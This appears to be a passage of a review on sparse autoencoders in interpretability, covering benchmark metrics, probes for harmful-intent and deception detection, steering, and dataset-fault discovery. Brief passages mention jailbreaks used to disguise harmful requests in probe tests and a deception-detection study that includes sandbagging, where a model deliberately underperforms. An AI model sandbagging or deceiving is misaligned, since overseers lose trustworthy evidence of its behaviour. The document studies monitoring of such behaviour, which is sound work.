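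An autoencoder type can lead on most of SAEBench's tests and still come last at recovering known features from artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types on SynthSAEBench with about 100 active latents. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. This is not a fair comparison of the designs, because they carried over settings from their own artificial data, which may have suited some types better than others.

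Two findings independently support the conclusion that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better practical results. Absorption improves sparsity without worsening reconstruction, and in the experiment with 3,200 planted features, autoencoders with the same explained variance recovered between 7% and 43% of the features. Independent support matters here because noise in a test weakens its correlation with everything, including reconstruction, so a useful metric could look useless when the tests are noisy.

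Small improvements are the hardest to judge. Chanin trained four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in their number of nested groups, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the four designs with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On SCR with 10 latents removed, a different design came first with each seed. A developer who makes a minor change to a design can therefore measure its effect on reconstruction precisely, but the winner on most of the other tests would depend largely on chance.

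## Do sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than simple classifiers?

Most of SAEBench's tests compare autoencoders only with one another. Concept detection is a convenient task for comparing them with simpler methods, because linear probes already do it with little compute and the errors are easy to count.

### Why a few latents might beat thousands of numbers

An ordinary linear probe has so many weights, one for each number in the activation, that it can pick up patterns nobody intended. Suppose nearly all the harmful requests in a training set are in English, while many of the harmless ones are in other languages. The probe can reduce its training error by giving some weight to the direction for English, but it will then miss harmful requests in French.

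Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished three things that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples, and more data removes it. A spurious correlation, like the one with English, holds for all data of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary test set won't expose it. True signal also holds for new kinds of data.

Researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help a probe detect the intended concept. If an autoencoder's latents match the model's concepts, a probe limited to a few latents should use the ones for danger or violence and have none left for incidental details. The probe might do slightly worse on familiar data, because the autoencoder loses some information, but it should do better on unfamiliar data.

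### 113 tasks under four kinds of difficulty

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which later became the basis of the sae-probes test. The probes classify, for example, whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 20. They repeated the main experiments on a Llama model.

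The autoencoders had between 16,000 and a million latents, most of them irrelevant to any given task. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the latents by how differently they behaved on the two classes:

difference for latent *i* = |average of *zᵢ* on "yes" examples − average of *zᵢ* on "no" examples|

The sparse autoencoder method used a linear probe trained on only the top 16 or 128 latents. Five baseline methods used the raw activations: an ordinary linear probe, a probe on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a combination of decision trees, and a small neural network. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

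With so many tasks, autoencoder probes will win some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task before seeing the test results. They picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baseline methods and once with the autoencoder probes added, to see whether the probes improved the results. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow.

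Adding a method can make the result worse. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. Someone who chooses between them by validation score would pick the autoencoder probe and get a test score of 0.88 instead of 0.90.

With plentiful, balanced data, an autoencoder probe was the best choice on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. This was no surprise, because an ordinary probe has little trouble under such conditions. The harder conditions were meant to give autoencoders an opening:

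| Condition | What changed | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with test texts in another language, with altered names or otherwise unlike the training texts | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

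Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary linear probe in the label noise and shifted data tests, because the validation data would not have represented the test data well.

The results on shifted data contradict the original expectation most directly. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French texts. The latent's description was "mentions of living rooms", yet it was less active on the phrase in every other language tested than in English, and completely inactive in French. The probe used the right latent rather than an irrelevant detail, but that latent was narrower than its description.

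Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baseline methods did best there on average, which may have favoured the baselines. At a layer where no single latent matches a concept, an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions, but a probe restricted to 16 latents may not be able to. They also acknowledged that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

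### Evidence spread over a whole text

A probe that reads only the last token can miss evidence from earlier in the text. In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reported that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting harmful requests related to biological weapons when a classifier could use the whole text. The researchers max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations, taking the highest value of each latent and each activation entry anywhere in the prompt.

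On synthetic prompts, classifiers that used latents did as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", classifiers that used raw activations did slightly better in the larger of two models. The difference was largest on synthetic prompts converted into other languages and encodings, where classifiers scored 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. Bricken and colleagues described this work as preliminary and still called raw activations a strong baseline.

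Their latents therefore still worked well when the language changed, unlike the latent for "living room". The autoencoder had seen extra biology text during training, and the classifier could use many latents from the whole prompt, so either difference might explain the contrast. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* also reports that autoencoder probes for personal information, trained on synthetic text, worked much better on real text than other probes did. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result.

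Max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually means little by itself. The maxima of different entries may also come from different tokens, so the pooled vector may not resemble any activation the model produced.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. If *xₜ* is the raw activation on token *t*, the probe learns two directions, *q* and *v*, and computes

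output = Σₜ *wₜ*(*xₜ*·*v*), where *wₜ* = exp(*xₜ*·*q*) / Σₛ exp(*xₛ*·*q*)

The direction *v* scores each token for the concept, and *q* determines each token's weight *wₜ*. The weights add up to 1. If *v* gives three tokens the scores 0, 5 and 0, and their weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is 4. A probe with the same *v* that read only the last token would output 0.

| Comparison | Tasks won by autoencoder probes |
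|---|---|
| Last-token latents against last-token baselines | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled latents against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Either kind of latent probe against baselines that include the attention probe | 8.7% |

Someone who saw only the second comparison would have concluded that autoencoders were useful on a fifth of tasks. The percentages are rough, though. Kantamneni and colleagues drew 60 tasks at random for the work on pooling, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the differences between them amount to only a few tasks.

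Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels were more optimistic about sparse autoencoders at first. They originally titled an online post about the project "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and reported that the attention probe had removed most of the autoencoders' advantage. Ordinary probes had also matched the autoencoders at finding faults in datasets, the subject of the case studies that had most excited the two researchers.

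Other favourable results also relied on weaker baselines. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used activations from a version of GPT-4o to try to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled latents beat raw activations, but the probes on raw activations used only the last token or max-pooling, so the objection about attention applies here too. They recommended latents only when computing power is limited while the model is running. Otherwise they preferred to add a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train an ordinary probe on the activations that follow, which also needed less training data.

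The choice of baseline may not explain every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compared the results of Kantamneni and colleagues with those of Gallifant and colleagues, whose study favoured sparse autoencoders and used only last-token baselines. Both studies tried pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Finding the reason would require repeating the comparison with the same model, data, selection of latents and classifier.

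### Whether newer autoencoders made better probes

If the standard scores measured progress towards finding a model's concepts, probes on autoencoder latents should have improved along with them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight types of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. All had about 16,000 latents and used the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction at a given L0 improved substantially over this period, but probes on 16 latents did only slightly better with the newer types. That trend was not statistically significant, and the spread between tasks was much larger than the gain.

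Sparsity did not help either. Among the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, those with a higher L0, meaning more latents active at once, gave better probes. The total number of latents in the autoencoder made little difference. Probes that used 128 latents also beat probes that used 16.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a study of one practical task, detecting whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. To make this difficult, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

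The probes' training set had 4,046 examples. Their test set had 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set and about 0.999 on the test set.

A probe on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But it fell further behind the ordinary probe on the out-of-distribution examples, the reverse of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

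They suspected that the autoencoders lacked features specific to chat because they had not been trained on the model's own replies. Finetuning the autoencoders on real chats closed about half of the gap. Training new ones entirely on chats worked no better, and adding the probe's harmful prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

The autoencoders had also discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the reconstructed activations, where the number of latents is not a constraint, and measured how much performance fell compared with probes on the original activations:

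| Autoencoder | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original autoencoder, the loss was more than 25 times as large on out-of-distribution examples as on familiar ones. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the score used elsewhere in the study, the ordinary probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one about once in 1,000 pairs, and the probe on reconstructions did so about once in 20. An average reconstruction error would not show this difference. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that a classifier trained only on what their autoencoder failed to reconstruct did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations. They suggested shrinkage as a cause, because latents that are too weak leave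 part of every feature out of the reconstruction.

The study is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the study could not have found a large advantage for an autoencoder probe, though Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie in its favour. They had also used autoencoder latents to find and remove spurious patterns from the training data before training any probes, which helped the ordinary probe too. The result still contributed to the team's decision to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

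Studies of deception have mostly found no advantage for sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues report that researchers at Apollo Research also found ordinary probes better than autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two at only one layer of Gemma-2-27B and found no clear improvement from using autoencoder latents. Probes on raw activations did slightly better overall. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure about harm, where latents improved some of the probes, perhaps by separating deception from other safety-related signals.

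### What might have gone wrong

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and guessed that more than one was correct. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of latents for it. The label may also depend partly on the judgement of the people who wrote the datasets, although an ordinary probe's success on new data would then be surprising. In hindsight, the researchers were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat an ordinary probe.

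Another possibility is that the model uses suitable concepts, but the autoencoder learned them badly or missed some. Artificial data can show whether this alone is enough to cause a gap, because every concept in it is a direction by construction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that, on an artificial model, probes trained with labels detected features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the latents of the best autoencoder. Some gap was to be expected because the latents were learned without labels, but it appeared even though the data exactly satisfied the assumptions behind autoencoders. Among the autoencoders, the Matryoshka type detected features best, although it reconstructed poorly and came last in Korznikov and colleagues' test on the same data.

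Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to locate the fault more precisely. They created artificial activations from known concepts and tested detectors on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. Ordinary probes can fail here for the same reason that a threshold failed on the pentagon of features, where two active features made an inactive one look active. An alternative is to search separately for the best sparse explanation of each activation *y*, given a set of directions *W*:

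minimise ½‖*y* − *Wh*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁ over *h*

This search led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it used the true directions, even with 10,000 concepts, but with an autoencoder's directions it did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the directions were the main problem. They then tried classical dictionary learning, an older method that alternates between searching for the best *h* and adjusting *W*. It reached 92% on new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for an ordinary probe. With thousands of concepts, it also learned poor directions and did worse than the probe.

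On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy over eight text-classification tasks was 95.79% for classical dictionary learning, 95.62% for an ordinary probe and 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder. Dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks, so a sparse description of activations doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But its lead over the probe was very small, and the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Based on the artificial experiments, the benefit should be larger when known combinations of concepts are held back from training, but nobody has a collection of natural texts split this way.

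Smith and colleagues' last explanation is that an autoencoder may represent spurious patterns as neatly as relevant ones. The usual method ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, so a spurious latent can rank above a relevant one. In the example with English, suppose a latent for dangerous requests averages 0.8 on harmful examples and 0.1 on harmless ones, while a latent for English averages 1.0 and 0.2. The differences are 0.7 and 0.8, so the latent for English ranks first. A short list of latents protects against spurious patterns only if someone chooses the latents by what they mean.

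On three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant. AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. If the best latent is inactive on French text, dropping the others does not make it active.

The same idea worked better without an autoencoder. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They took the top 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on role-playing scenarios involving deception. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would carry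 over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated components, using only the role-playing data.

Choosing components by their descriptions raised the AUROC on reports about insider trading from 0.706 for an ordinary probe to 0.881. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. When Yoo and Skapars chose components using labelled examples from the new tasks, they reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the descriptions had achieved 78% of that gain on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. A third task was too easy to give an informative comparison. As a control, they tested the 19 components with the largest variance, which did much worse on both difficult tasks. The benefit therefore came from choosing components by their meaning and not simply from using fewer of them. The experiment covers only one model, one layer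 and one training set.

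## Do more interpretable autoencoders give better control of a model's output?

Researchers can also use a latent to change what a model writes, which they call steering. Detecting a concept depends on the encoder and steering depends on the decoder, so a latent can be good at one and bad at the other.

To steer with a latent, a researcher adds its direction to the model's activation while the model is writing:

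*x*_steered = *x* + *αmv*

Here *x* is the original activation, *v* is the latent's direction, *m* is the highest value the latent normally reaches, and *α* is the steering factor, which sets the strength. If *x* is (2, 1), *v* is (0.6, 0.8), *m* is 10 and *α* is 0.5, the researcher adds 0.5 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the model continues from (5, 5). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives the example of a latent for cake. When asked about its favourite food, the model first answers mango, but it answers cake once the latent is amplified.

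### How AxBench scores a steered response

A steered response can fail by leaving out the concept, by ignoring the question or by turning into nonsense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, therefore had a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept (*C*), whether it relates to the instruction (*I*) and whether it is fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

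score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

| Response when steering towards cake | *C*, *I*, *F* | Ordinary average | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers well and mentions cake naturally | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers well but mentions cake awkwardly | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Answers well without mentioning cake | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Repeats the word "cake" | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

As any rating approaches zero, its fraction grows without limit and the score falls to zero. With an ordinary average, an unsteered model could score 1.33 by answering normally.

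The lowest score above zero is 1, for a response rated 1 on everything. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of responses scored above zero.

### AxBench's results

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of an autoencoder's latents. They tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions per concept, chose the best factor using five of the instructions and scored the responses to the other five. The choice of factor matters because, with every method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction.

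For comparison, they prompted the model to include the concept, and they also finetuned the model (trained it further on examples). Other methods learned a direction from up to 144 labelled examples per concept. The table also shows each method's AUROC at detecting the same concepts.

| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that learns small edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
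| Full finetuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (finetuning that trains a few added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent that best detects the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

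Difference-in-means, a simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, beat the latents. Prompting did best overall, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model.

Choosing latents by how well they detected the labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but it did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Evidently, a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not always make the model write about the concept.

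The comparison put autoencoders at a disadvantage because the concepts came from automatically written descriptions of their latents. Wu and colleagues said these descriptions often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, the latent is used to produce a concept it does not represent, while the other methods can still learn that concept from the examples. Wu and colleagues accepted that bad descriptions partly explained the autoencoders' low scores.

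### Latents that respond to a concept without producing it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) blamed the choice of latents. They distinguished input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. To find the words a latent promotes, they multiplied its direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for every token, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

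A latent's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then looked at the listed token that the model ranked highest:

output score = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

Here *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank among all possible next tokens and *V* is the vocabulary size. The formula can omit the value before amplification because that value is close to zero after a neutral opening.

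One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In general, input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few latents scored high on both.

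Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
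| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting latents closed much of the gap to finetuning, though prompting still scored about twice as high. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their selected latents with the scores Wu and colleagues reported. Against their own unselected latents, selection raised scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the difference arose because their latents already scored higher than Wu and colleagues' before selection, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge.

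The selected latents also cover fewer concepts, because the filter drops each concept whose latent has a low output score. The other methods' averages include every concept in the test. Steering towards a dropped concept would require finding another latent or using another method.

Later work supports the distinction between what activates a latent and what it produces. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe both for latents in Gemma-2-2B. Among the latents with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, a latent might be active on words about cats but promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". An ordinary autointerpretability score would not reveal this difference.

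In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) also used latents to try to remove knowledge, aiming to stop two small models from answering questions on a hazardous subject. Changing individual latents with a clear meaning blocked some answers and did little damage elsewhere. Covering more of the subject required changing several latents at once, which had side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing finetuning method. The knowledge also remained in the models' weights, since the method changes only activations. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve considerably.

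### Ninety autoencoders

These studies compare latents with other methods, but a developer choosing between autoencoders needs to know whether the one with the higher interpretability score will also steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests this with 90 autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five autoencoder types and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 50 to 820).

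The researchers gave each autoencoder two scores, both averaged over 100 randomly chosen latents. One was SAEBench's autointerpretability score, and the other was AxBench's steering score, with the latent's description as the concept. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the 90 autoencoders, tau was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder is also the better one for steering in (1 + 0.298)/2, or about 65%, of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau is 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

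The agreement depended strongly on sparsity:

| L0 | Tau | Pairs ranked the same way, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the value for the sparsest group differs significantly from zero. The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore exist because sparser autoencoders tend to do better on both scores. If so, the interpretability score would add little for someone who already knew L0.

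Reconstruction predicted steering even less well. The tau between explained variance and steering was −0.195, so in about 60% of pairs the autoencoder that reconstructed activations better steered worse. Sparsity may explain this too, since a higher L0 makes reconstruction easier.

The researchers also tried steering with only the most interpretable tenth of each autoencoder's latents. The average steering score was 35% lower on Gemma-2-2B and 19% lower on Gemma-2-9B than with all the tested latents, but 10% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B. One latent for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another had an interpretability score of only 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32.

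The second example shows a weakness in the steering score. The latent's description was "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which fits almost any text, so a judge could give a high concept rating to a response that the latent had hardly affected. Vague descriptions can therefore lower the interpretability score and raise the steering score, which makes the two seem less related than they are. Wrong descriptions lower both scores, which has the opposite effect.

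Both scores also rely on ratings from language models, and random errors in those ratings pull tau towards zero. Scoring only five responses per latent, most of which probably received a zero, has the same effect. The true relationship could therefore be stronger than 0.30, but a developer can use only the measured scores.

### Latents chosen for their effect

Most latents steer poorly, so the researchers repeated the comparison with latents chosen for their effect on the model. They measured how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

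change = −log *p*_after − (−log *p*_before)

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its negative natural log changes by 0.22 − 1.61 = −1.39. The researchers selected latents with large changes in either direction, since both mean that the latent strongly affects the output.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
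| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

When latents were selected by confidence, the tau between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. A tau of 0.08 means that the two measures ranked about 54% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order. Of the five types of autoencoder, only TopK still showed a clear link, with a tau of 0.47.

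This result is weaker than it first appears. The interpretability score was still the average over the autoencoder's 100 random latents, while the steering score now came from a few selected ones. The comparison therefore shows that an autoencoder's average interpretability does not predict how well its most influential latents steer, but not whether the more interpretable of those latents steer better. The researchers also tried several selections for each autoencoder, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best. Because the scores are noisy, keeping the highest inflates the steering score and can hide a real correlation.

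### Steering comparisons in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering by changing how latents are labeled. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

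AxBench had also used labelled examples to choose latents, without any benefit. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the topics with a good match. Their topics were also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's original concepts. LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their latents with its published score on the original concepts.

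In their experiments, unlike the earlier ones, selecting latents by output score helped only modestly, and autoencoders with a high L0 steered about as well as very sparse ones. They also found that the judge gave some responses a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the topic. Even so, they don't recommend steering for deployed products, and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model. They see its value in research, where a successful intervention confirms that a label describes what a latent does.

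*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and that adding similar latents that share the concept can improve the result. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares methods at settings that change the model's output distribution by the same amount, so that no method scores better just because it changes the output more.

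*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods, including autoencoder latents, on more realistic tasks, such as following formatting rules and using software tools. Prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and at completing the next step of a task, on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, steering along a principal component slightly beat prompting at deciding whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline, by 42.0% to 40.5%. But it succeeded at the next step only 16.25% of the time, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Scoring only the first response would therefore have wrongly ranked steering above prompting.

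Steering with latents has done better in comparisons with other directions than in comparisons with prompts. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a latent with a difference-in-means direction, computed from a set of maths problems, for steering models to reason step by step when the prompt asks for a direct answer. The latent improved accuracy more on every model tested and also helped on a second benchmark, where the difference-in-means direction did poorly. The researchers suggest that this direction captured details of the maths problems, while the latent isolated the reasoning itself.

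## Where have sparse autoencoders been useful?

The detection and steering experiments used concepts chosen in advance, such as harmful intent or cake. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is why sparse autoencoders did badly. Other methods work well for known concepts, since a probe can learn one from examples and a chat model will usually include one when asked. Listing concepts that nobody has thought of is much harder, and an autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates. They therefore recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

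"Unknown" here means that the researcher does not know which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. An editor, for example, knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

Peng and colleagues add that faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. A monitor built on a latent for threats fails whenever the latent misses a threat. But a researcher who uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more readers can then test it without the latent, by labeling the headlines directly.

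Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model had written that line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second. They confirmed this by intervening on the model.

### Faults in datasets

Sparse autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data on harmful requests while they were preparing it. They looked at the sparse autoencoder latents that best separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but every harmful example was an instruction. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by checking whether the user had asked a question. They doubted that they would have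 noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find two similar faults, then tried to find them again without one. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent active mainly on full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They got the same result from an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where its output was highest on punctuation.

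The other fault was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences that activated it were ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the language models more often than the probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

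Smith and colleagues accept that the simpler method would probably have worked for them too. Autoencoders still have a practical advantage, because Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe combines everything it has learned into one direction, while latents can reveal several separate cues. If a fault is only the third most useful cue, it might be hard to see in the probe's strongest examples.

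Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for faults without any labels. They ran each document through a language model, recorded which latents were active anywhere in it, and looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*)*p*(*j*))] / −log *p*(*i*, *j*)

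Here *p*(*i*) is the share of documents in which latent *i* is active, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share in which both are. The result is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. If two latents each appear in 10% of documents and appear together in 8%, the result is log 8 / log 12.5, or about 0.82. Jiang and colleagues then dropped pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet".

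They applied this to 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model. Mathematics and lists in the prompts were correlated with "hope" in the responses, because answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some coding questions that had several parts and mentioned a character.

A language model that read the same data in batches did not report this correlation. It was also unreliable when Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted correlations among 990 ordinary ones. Its findings depended on the order of the texts, while the autoencoder recovered the planted correlations. The autoencoder therefore had an advantage over one plausible alternative. A program that counts repeated phrases might have caught "I hope it is correct", but it would have struggled with another of the planted patterns,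 conservative economic opinions in an academic tone.

### Hypotheses from labelled text

The best evidence for the proposal comes from work by Movva and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues summarise. The data are texts with an outcome attached, such as headlines with the number of readers they attracted, or speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. The method has three steps:

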